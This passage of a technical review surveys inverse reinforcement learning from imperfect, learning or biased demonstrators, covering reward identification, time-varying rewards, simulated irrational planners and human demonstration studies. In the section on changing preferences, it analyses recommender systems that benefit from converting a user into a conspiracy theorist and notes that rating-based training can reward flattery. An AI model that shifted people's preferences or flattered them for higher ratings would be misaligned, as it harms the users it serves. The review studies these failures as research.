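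| Learner | Finding the best action | Matching the Boltzmann policy | Matching the reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Boltzmann | open | open | possible |

A predictor can find a no-regret learner's best action without statistics by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. The predictor's loss at each step is then the learner's loss at the previous step, so with rewards between 0 and 1 its total loss is at most the learner's regret plus 1. For the commuter, that is at most 11 in 1,000 trips. With many states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the regret plus the number of states.

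The sizes of the rewards cannot be recovered, just as they could not be with a flawless demonstrator. A commuter who takes the same road from the first trip onwards has zero regret whether the roads are worth 1 and 0 or are both worth 0.5. The safest guess is halfway between these pairs, at 0.75 and 0.25, and under either pair it is wrong by 0.25 at every step forever. The Boltzmann policies for the two pairs also differ, so no predicted policy can be close to both.

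Exploration doesn't necessarily help. The commuter who tries the worse road on trips 1, 2, 4 and 8 could try it on the same trips if it were worth 0.9. The no-regret condition limits the total reward lost to mistakes, but it doesn't require larger mistakes to be rarer than smaller ones.

How often a Boltzmann learner makes mistakes depends on the difference in reward between actions, so the predictor can infer rewards from how often the learner chooses each action. It treats each action's share of the whole record as a Boltzmann probability and solves for the rewards, fixing their sum in advance because the choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Suppose the true gap in reward between two roads is ln 4, or 1.39, and a commuter with β = 1 knows nothing about the rewards for the first 20 trips but knows them exactly from then on. The commuter is expected to choose the better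 road on 10 of the first 20 trips and on 80% of later trips. These expected counts give an estimated gap of 1.05 after 100 trips, 1.35 after 1,000 and 1.38 after 10,000.

Pooling the whole record ruined the estimate for the thirsty animal, but it works for this commuter because the early mistakes are a shrinking part of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's summed error grows like √T, then with high probability the predictor's summed error grows only slightly faster. But the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, and it applies only once the learner has tried every action, which can take a very long time if β is high.

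At least for a single repeated choice, the result for reward values partly fills the two open entries, because it also gives a guarantee for the best action. If every estimated reward is within δ of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The conjecture that an algorithm can do better in this setting remains open. Its total error would grow at most in proportion to β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions, without the penalty for rare actions.

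Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the best action alone may be of little use in a new environment, and that the Boltzmann learner is unrealistic because it eventually has to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

### A new reward at every step

The commuter's rise from 50% to 80% good choices is also consistent with having known both roads from the start. The roads may have been equally attractive for 20 trips before one became better.

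The problem is general. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task of T steps in which the reward may be different at each step. Under the entropy model, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the rewards

r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here π_t is the policy at step t, E is the average over next states, and ν_t can be any function of the state, but must be zero after the last step. If ν is zero at every step, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it, which restates the behaviour without explaining it. Other choices of ν add potential shaping, with a potential that can change from step to step.

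The problem is that allowing a free reward at every step leaves more unknowns than equations. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the formula gives 800 equations for 800 unknown rewards and 200 unknown values of ν, so there is always a solution. A fixed reward has only 40 unknowns, plus the same 200 values of ν, and doesn't fit most policies that vary over time. The observer therefore learns something when a fixed reward does fit. Free rewards also can't be used to make forecasts, because the first 20 steps don't restrict the reward at step 21.

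The observer has to assume something about how rewards change to get a useful answer. Earlier methods assumed either a particular form of drift, such as a random walk, or a known number of phases. Shehab and colleagues instead look for the rewards with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that one fixed reward can explain. It then repeats this for the earlier steps until it reaches the beginning. The algorithm tests whether one reward can explain a stretch by solving a set of linear equations, and it uses a bisection search to keep the number of tests small.

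Shehab and colleagues prove that taking the longest possible stretch each time gives the fewest switches, because each stretch reaches at least as far back as the corresponding stretch in any other solution. It doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards the algorithm picks for a later stretch. A different pick changes the value of reaching the end of the earlier stretch, but adding the same potential at every step of that stretch offsets the change.

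If an animal is thirsty for ten steps and then sated for ten, and its choices don't affect what happens next, the algorithm finds one switch, with a reward gap of 2.9 both before and after it. If thirst instead fades gradually, so that the share of water choices falls from 95% to 90% and then 80%, every step needs its own reward, and assuming the fewest switches doesn't help.

Shehab and colleagues' other assumption suits this gradual case better. It is that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few unknown features, whose weights may change freely. One feature for "water rather than nest" would be enough here. The smallest number of features is hard to compute exactly, so they use a convex approximation, which a computer can solve efficiently.

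Both methods start from the demonstrator's policy at each step. One run of the task shows only one choice per step, so in practice the observer needs many runs in which the reward changes at the same times. Shehab and colleagues extend their methods to policies estimated from finite samples, but that doesn't help with an animal that becomes thirsty at a different time each day. The entropy model also assumes that the demonstrator knows all later rewards when it plans. An animal with this knowledge would leave for a distant nest before its thirst was gone. A real animal may stay at the water until it is no longer thirsty, and the method would then infer the wrong rewards or the wrong time for the switch.

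### Following a reward that moves

An observer who sees one long record can instead update a running estimate and let old evidence fade. Let p be the estimated probability that the animal picks water, and let x be 1 if it has just done so and 0 if not. After each choice, the observer replaces p with

p + μ(x − p)

where μ is the *step size*. If μ is 1 divided by the number of choices so far, p is the pooled average. After 1,000 choices by a thirsty animal, it would take about 1,000 more by a sated one to bring p down to 50%. With a constant μ of 0.1, it takes about seven.

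The drawback is that with μ = 0.1, p keeps fluctuating around the true 95% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, however long the animal stays thirsty. One standard deviation either way spans 90% to 100%, which corresponds to a gap anywhere from 2.2 to infinity. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points, but p then takes about 69 choices to fall to 50% after a switch.

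Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses a more elaborate tracker with a constant step size. An observer watches other agents learn and sees noisy *gradients*, which give the direction and steepness of the reward's increase at the points those agents try. The algorithm uses these gradients to guide a random walk that spends more time where the reward is high. The logarithm of the time spent in each place estimates the reward, up to a constant and a known scale.

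Krishnamurthy lets the reward jump at random between a finite number of forms, and the observer doesn't know when it jumps. In the limit of small step sizes, the outcome depends on how quickly the reward switches compared with how quickly the algorithm adapts. If the reward switches much more slowly, the algorithm in effect faces a fixed reward. If the two speeds are similar, the algorithm's behaviour switches along with the reward. If the reward switches much faster, the algorithm recovers only an average of the forms, weighted by how much of the time each applies.

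That last outcome is the pooling problem again. If the animal's goal switched every three choices, p would hover around 50% for an observer with μ = 0.01. Choosing a suitable step size therefore requires some idea of how often goals change. Krishnamurthy's observer also has much more information than most because it sees gradients, which show how the reward would change if the agent acted slightly differently, while a record of choices shows only what the agent did.

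### When the system changes what people want

In these models the reward changes by itself. To cover AI systems that cause the change, Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. The AI system takes the actions, and the rewards are those of the person it serves. The model adds a variable θ to the ordinary state s. θ is the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how they judge events. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes s and θ to s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can be applied to any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state of mind.

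In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. His two selves judge the system's actions as follows:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

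No policy is best in both rows. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, because someone has to decide which reward function to judge policies by.

Most readers will side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second example, about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana is glad of it. Many people would side with energised Diana, who is the influenced self. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the numbers can both protect Bob and help Diana.

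### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system might maximise. Three of them accept the person's judgement at some moment without asking how it came about:

- *Real-time reward* lets the current self judge each step. Over two steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 against 30. Carroll and colleagues consider this close to what recommender systems do when they use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks.
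- *Final reward* lets the last self judge everything. Converting Bob then pays even in a single step, by 100 to 10. Training a language model on human ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them, and flattery can raise the rating.
- *Myopic reward* looks only at the present step. It leaves natural Bob alone but keeps feeding an influenced one. It also favours clickbait, which pays at once and costs the user's trust later.

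Another three appoint a particular judge:

- *Initial reward* uses the self the system first met. This protects natural Bob, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and will even reconvert him if he recovers by chance. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet and would hate the life once he had it. The system pushes him into it and keeps him there.
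- *Natural shifts reward* uses the selves the person would have had without the system. It gives up on improving on that course, and it still makes the poet miserable.
- *Privileged reward* uses one self that the designers consider correct, so everything depends on their choice.

The remaining two objectives restrict influence directly. *Constrained real-time reward* permits only policies under which the person's states of mind develop as they would have without the system. *ParetoUD*, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among these, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Both objectives protect Bob, but they also forbid the trainer to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives can either lead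 to unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With a short horizon, the system won't manipulate users slowly, but it also won't account for the long-term harm of clickbait. A longer horizon lets it account for that harm but also gives it time to benefit from Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove this second effect for a class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

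### Objections to the model of influence

Carroll and colleagues show that θ can always be made part of the state, as with the animal's thirst, once someone has chosen an objective. The result is an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward, though its state may have to include the whole history. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the objective has to be chosen first. If the designer lets the current θ determine the reward at each step, the objective is real-time reward, which converts Bob. Bob's recommender has to decide which of his wants to serve, whereas the animal's observer only had to describe what the animal wanted at each moment.

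Another reply is that people have a single true reward beneath their changing moods and opinions. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, and they argue that an observer couldn't identify such a reward even if it existed. The observer would need either a correct model of everything that distorts people's choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone, or a person who is perfectly informed and impartial.

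The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. The conclusion is also not an impossibility theorem, because it covers only eight of the possible objectives. Three of the definitions (natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, which Carroll and colleagues concede can be hard to determine.

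They also assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change θ. They suggest learning these from data by grouping people according to state of mind and inferring one reward function per group, which requires someone to observe θ. Repeating the inference periodically may not protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, his behaviour will show that he wants more conspiracy content.

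In newer work on demonstrators who are still learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They treat the viewer's reward as fixed, whereas in the model by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender may have created the taste for thrillers. The viewing record could be the same in either case, so its interpretation depends on the choice of model. The company running the recommender could test for influence by withholding recommendations from a random group of viewers and comparing what the two groups come to watch. A difference would show that the recommendations had changed people's behaviour, but not whether they had changed viewers' tastes or helped them find films they would have liked all along.

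## Simulation experiments in which the true reward is known

A driver's true reward is unknown, so records of real driving can't be used to measure directly how far an inferred reward is from it. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the reward and programs a demonstrator to pursue it with a particular kind of error. The experimenter then applies an IRL method to the demonstrator's behaviour alone and compares the inferred reward with the chosen one.

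Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) did not use volunteers in *Human irrationality* because researchers can't assign a bias to a person, and people's biases may also distort the rewards they report.

### Eight kinds of irrational planning

Chan and colleagues started from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state for a rational planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · (r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

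The planner considers each action a, averages over the possible next states s′ and takes the best result. Changing one part of the equation at a time gave eight irrational planners:

| Irrationality | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The planner no longer always takes the best action |
| Illusion of control | The planner misjudges how reliably actions have their likeliest outcome |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
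| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Extremal | The best moment counts for more than the sum of all moments |
| Myopic discounting | The discount factor is too low |
| Myopic planning | The planner looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The planner discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

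Each irrationality has an adjustable strength. The first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate rewards. The observer knew the demonstrator's irrationality and its strength, and calculated the exact probability of every candidate after 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and an observer who had seen no behaviour would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

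With 30 steps, every irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inference than a rational demonstrator did. Optimism led to the best inference, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann errors with β = 10. The best setting for the illusion of control was its reverse, in which the demonstrator treats outcomes as nearly random. If an action succeeds 90% of the time, this demonstrator plans as if it succeeds about 55% of the time.

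The proofs about Boltzmann-rational demonstrators showed that choice probabilities can reveal the size of a preference, but most of these planners make no random errors. They are informative because their behaviour varies more with the reward than a rational demonstrator's does. In a small grid with a hole and two rewards, a rational demonstrator detours around the hole to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who looks five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing, so the route reveals its value.

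The comparison somewhat favours irrationality, because Chan and colleagues compared the best of several settings for each type with a single rational planner. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

They found a similar effect in a simulated car that had to merge between two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a uniform guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough. The log loss fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

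A second inference method estimated all the reward weights together. It started its search from the true weights, which a real observer would not know. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver.

### A short-sighted demonstrator and the wrong model

These gains depend on the observer knowing how the demonstrator is irrational. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed Boltzmann errors with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator was doing. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one irrationality and another. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

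One of their grid examples has a myopic demonstrator, and a version with simpler numbers shows how evidence can be worse than no evidence. A demonstrator who sees only four steps ahead stands between two rewards. The lower one is three steps away and worth 1. The upper one is six steps away, and the observer thinks it equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The demonstrator goes to the lower one.

With γ = 0.9, the lower reward is worth 0.73 at the start. The upper one is worth 0.53 if its reward is 1 and 2.13 if its reward is 4. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 would go down 88% of the time if the upper reward were 1, and less than one time in a million if it were 4. An observer who assumes this model and sees the demonstrator go down becomes almost certain that the upper reward is 1. But the demonstrator can't see as far as the upper reward and would have gone down in either case,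 so the observer should have stayed at 50%. If the upper reward is really 4, the observer's log loss is 13.8, compared with 0.69 if it had stayed at 50%.

A roughly correct model of the demonstrator's irrationality avoids much of this damage. In many of the random problems, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann errors. An observer who mistook one form of myopia for the other also did better. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them. They did not test this with people, and dangerous driving would have to be demonstrated in a simulator.

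### Learning the biases along with the reward

An observer who doesn't know a demonstrator's bias might try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Once it has learned to plan as the demonstrator does, the observer can adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

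Because any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. They then tried two further assumptions separately:

- The observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. The network learns to plan from those tasks and then infers the reward in the others.
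- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts its planning and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrations came from mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards in seven of the squares. There were twelve demonstrators. Six were an optimal planner, a myopic one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The other six were the same with Boltzmann noise added. The naive discounter didn't foresee its own temptations, so it set off for a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated discounter foresaw them and took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward.

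Each method had 8,000 demonstrated policies. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of them came with the reward attached. The score is the return of an agent that plans perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. These are averages over the demonstrators:

| Planner used for inference | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
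| Network trained on a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation for an optimal planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but without noise it did no better than assuming optimality. The advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

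Shah and colleagues call the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases modest because the network plans only approximately. They conclude that replacing exact planning with a network loses more return than learning the biases gains. The full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98% of the best return, against 87% to 89% for the two learned planners. With noise, the exact planner fell to 48% because it treated every slip as deliberate, and both learned planners did much better.

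Without the starting assumption of near-optimality, the score fell to 3%. This is expected, because the data cannot distinguish a planner that maximizes a reward from one that minimizes its negative.

An inferred reward could also score highly if it has the right best square but wrong values everywhere else, because an agent can do well in these mazes by finding the best square and staying there. Even a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square therefore shows the observer most of what is needed for a high score.

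### Options the demonstrator never considered

An observer may understand how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, although a cheaper and larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

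In this model, the person is Boltzmann-rational but picks only from a *choice set*, the options they notice and can take. If the flashy packet is the only option, the shopper buys it with probability 1 under every reward, so the robot can learn nothing about the reward from the purchase. Suppose the robot thinks the shopper chose between the flashy packet and the plain one with β = 1, and considers it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 1 more or 1 less than the plain one. After one purchase of the flashy packet, the robot's belief that the shopper prefers it rises from 50% to 73%.

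Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids, where the reward depended on lava, a goal and the time taken. They gave the simulated person one random set of possible routes and let the observer assume another. The person always took the best route in their own set. *Regret* is the return lost compared with an observer who knew the true set, so a negative number means the mistake happened to help.

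| Who has the best route | The observer's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain it | Too small | 0.04 |
| Both sets contain it | Too large | −0.04 |
| Both sets contain it | Partly overlaps the true one | −0.001 |
| Only the observer's set contains it | Too large | 0.228 |
| Only the observer's set contains it | Partly overlaps the true one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because most mistakes were too small to change the robot's behaviour. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would pick the same route from either set. The average is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

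The error in the last row is dangerous because it can lead the observer to infer the opposite of the person's preference. A person who dislikes lava, and whose only available routes cross nine or ten squares of it, will choose nine. If the observer thinks the options were nine, five and none, the person seems to have chosen the most lava, and the observer infers that they like it. Each row covers 24 cases, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the mean regret of 2.059. This error is therefore rarely disastrous, at least with random choice sets.

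Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's choice sets are not random. In a fifth grid, they simulated a person who takes the word "goal" to mean that every route has to end there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava. This misunderstanding led to a regret of 0.666.

They suggest that an observer should err towards assuming too many options, because the worst inferences happen when the assumed set leaves out options the person had. The fourth row shows that assuming too many options still makes the inferences worse if the person couldn't take the best one.

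### Demonstrators who learn while observed

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more to an observer than one whose behaviour is steady.

In the smallest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the demonstrator prefers. If the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, a steady Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better action 83% of the time when ε = 0.1 and 60% of the time when ε = 0.4. When ε = 0.5, both actions are equally good and the observer learns nothing from the choices.

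Another demonstrator is a learner who doesn't know what the actions do and judges each by its last result. The learner's first choice is random. If it yields an apple, an apple lover will repeat the action 73% of the time and a banana lover 27%. These figures don't depend on ε, because the learner reacts to the fruit actually received. The steady demonstrator is more informative than the learner when ε is small but less informative when ε is large.

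Watching a demonstrator learn can reveal differences between rewards that potential shaping hides once behaviour is steady. In the chain from A to B to C, the step from B to C earned 1 under the original reward and −9 under the reshaped one, but the final policy was the same. After taking that step once, a learner whose estimates all start at zero will tend to repeat it under the original reward and to try waiting under the reshaped one. Giles and Chan tested four rewards related in this way. A steady demonstrator gave no information about which was the true one, but with a learner and β = 5, the observer became practically certain within 500 runs. The observer knew the learning rule and the starting estimates, and without them the early behaviour would be much harder to interpret.

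The results in a 5 by 5 grid depended on the amount of noise. The learner revealed more about the reward than the steady demonstrator with β = 2, but less with β = 10. In small random problems, each of the learner's runs was less informative than one by a steady demonstrator, but the learner's runs revealed more in total. Giles and Chan explain that a steady demonstrator repeatedly shows only which behaviour is best, whereas a learner reacts to many different experiences, including bad ones.

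An observer who mistook the learner for a steady demonstrator lost nearly all of this information. The grid had 25 candidate rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4%, and after 181 runs this observer had barely raised it. The opposite mistake, taking a steady demonstrator for a learner, was about as harmful. An observer who expected learning but had one detail of the learning rule wrong usually did much better, often giving the true reward a probability of 20% or more.

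The early runs did most of the harm, and later ones became easier to interpret as the learner settled down. This fits the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that pooling a learner's choices works in the long run, but 181 runs were too few for it to work here. Giles and Chan take the result as a reason to let people practise before recording starts.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, recovered a reward from the changes in behaviour themselves. Their demonstrator is a program that improves its policy after each experience by a standard rule:

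change in policy parameters = α · γᵗ · reward · gradient

The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and α is the learning rate. An observer who knows everything else in this equation can solve for the reward. But the observer sees only actions, so the method first estimates the policy at each stage by cloning it from a bundle of 15 consecutive episodes. Larger bundles provide more data but mix policies that differ more.

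In a 7 by 7 grid, an agent trained on the recovered reward earned an average of 57.8, about the same as the original program's 57.5. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The method depends on a small, known learning rate, and it did worse when the cloned network was much larger than the demonstrator's (46.9 with twice as many hidden units).

Sivakumar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the cloning error, but at the settings of their experiment it is useless unless successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The bound includes the term 4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ), where B is the bundle size and ε is the largest difference between successive policies. With B = 15 and γ = 0.999, this term is about 56,000ε, while the cloning error can never exceed 1. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure how much worse an ordinary IRL method would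 perform by ignoring the learning.

### Doing better than imperfect demonstrators

Another group of methods leaves the demonstrator's errors unexplained and relies on information about which demonstrations are better. T-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It looks for a reward under which better demonstrations have higher totals, using the rule

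P(j ranks above i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

where R_i and R_j are the totals for demonstrations i and j.

Suppose three drivers drift out of their lane six, four and two times, and an expert ranks the steadiest drive highest. A reward of −1 per drift gives totals of −6, −4 and −2, and each drive has an 88% probability of ranking above the next worst. An agent that maximises this reward will try never to drift, which none of the drivers managed.

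In tests on simulated walking and running robots, T-REX performed significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality in two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, without seeing the demonstrators' actions. Its success depends on behaviour continuing to improve as it follows the trend in the ranking beyond the demonstrations. If the expert had ranked motorway drives at 50, 60 and 70 kilometres per hour and preferred the fastest, T-REX could learn to drive at 200.

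D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, does not need the expert's ranking. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It then uses the resulting ranking as input to T-REX. The paper also derives conditions under which an agent can outperform its demonstrator.

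*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that more noise may not steadily worsen behaviour in complex tasks. A clone stuck against a wall, for example, may do better with some random movement. The paper also points out that both methods fix the reward before training the agent. The agent may then reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the learned reward is unreliable.

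A ranking also doesn't help when demonstrators are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with a limit ε on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with optimal behaviour. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

Suppose three roads lead home. Rewards are at least zero and add up to 1, and the true reward is 1 for road A and 0 for the others. One driver splits their trips equally between A and B, and another between A and C. Each loses 0.5 per trip on average, so the limit on each driver's loss is 0.5. The first driver's record is also compatible with a reward of 1 for B, but the second driver would then lose 1 per trip, so the second limit rules that reward out. The first limit rules out a reward of 1 for C in the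 same way.

A reward of 0.5 each for B and C is not ruled out, because both drivers would then lose only 0.25. To choose among the remaining rewards, the method takes the one under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a poor baseline such as random choice. In this example, that is the true reward.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. This can also hold when every demonstrator is poor, provided that each badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

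The main test used a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. It measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored with the recovered reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55 throughout because it gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared mistakes. A constant reward would give a shortfall of zero, the best possible score, although the rule for choosing among rewards is designed to avoid one.

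In a second test that avoids that weakness, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on demonstrations by five programs, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. They then checked how often the learned model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The rate averaged 70% for their method and 32% for the maximum-entropy method, compared with 50% for a constant reward.

The method's main requirement is that the limits be high enough to keep the true reward and low enough to exclude wrong ones. This is hard to meet outside a simulation, because nobody can calculate how much a person loses under an unknown reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. That requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad, which is close to the information T-REX needs.

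### Errors nobody thought to simulate

In all these experiments, the researchers programmed the demonstrator's errors. Chan and colleagues produced theirs by altering one equation, which gives a varied list but leaves out the touchscreen driver who slips equally often whatever is at stake and the late-braking driver who misjudges distances. They also tested each irrationality separately, although they note that people have several at once, including some that nobody has discovered.

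These simulations make the correct model look easier to obtain than it is, because the observer's best model is usually the same program that produced the behaviour. Shah and colleagues wanted a method that handles biases nobody has described, but they could test it only on ones they could describe. Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn at all like their simulated demonstrators.

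## Recordings of people performing tasks

Real people go wrong in ways that no researcher has chosen, and a recording of their actions seldom includes the reason.

### Where people's errors come from

Some errors are slips, which awkward controls make more likely. People often demonstrate a task to a robot arm by steering it remotely, which is harder than doing the task by hand. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) list missed grasps and noisy movement among the signs of low skill.

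Other errors come from false beliefs about the dynamics. Hong and colleagues cite research from 1981 showing that people underestimate the effect of inertia on objects in flight. A driver who similarly underestimated a car's inertia would brake late without wanting to.

People may also plan only a short way ahead, but Hong and colleagues studied this only with simulated demonstrators.

Experts also differ from one another. If two doctors treat the same condition differently, pooling their records makes their choices look random, even if each doctor is consistent. And some choices look like errors only because the record leaves out information the expert acted on.

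### Misjudged gravity in Lunar Lander

Besides proving their bound, Hong and colleagues tested with people whether a more accurate model of the demonstrator gives a more accurate inferred reward. Ten people from AI research groups at UC Berkeley played a version of Lunar Lander in which the landing pad was not always in the centre. The observer had to infer the reward's only unknown parameter, the pad's horizontal position as a fraction of the screen's width, from how they flew.

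The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. An observer who assumes the players were competent will therefore probably infer that the pad was closer to where they came down than it really was.

Hong and colleagues pooled the players' recordings and trained one network to copy how they played. The observer's model acted like this network with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, the error in the inferred position fell in all three layouts of the game, and small errors in the model never led to a very wrong reward. The pattern was similar when the observer always assumed a near-optimal pilot and the researchers varied how humanlike the demonstrator was.

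Part of this result was certain in advance, because mixing the demonstrator's own policy into the model always reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If the players fire a side engine 30% of the time in some state and a near-optimal pilot does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.03. With α = 0.5, the model predicts 60% and the divergence falls to 0.18. At α = 1, the model is the demonstrator's policy, so only sampling error remains.

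A researcher cannot improve a model of human pilots so directly. They might correct its account of pilots' beliefs about inertia but not about gravity. The pooled network also averages out the differences between the ten players. Still, the experiment shows that a bias taken from real play need not cause the severe failures that are possible in theory, at least when the reward has a single unknown parameter.

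### Skilled and unskilled operators

Mandlekar and colleagues measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations with a remotely controlled robot arm. Six other recordings came from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, who gave 50 demonstrations each, or 300 in total. The researchers then trained networks to copy the actions. One kind of network saw only the current state, and another also had a memory of earlier steps. The table gives their success rates in per cent:

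| Task | Current state, one skilled operator | Current state, six mixed operators | With memory, one skilled operator | With memory, six mixed operators |
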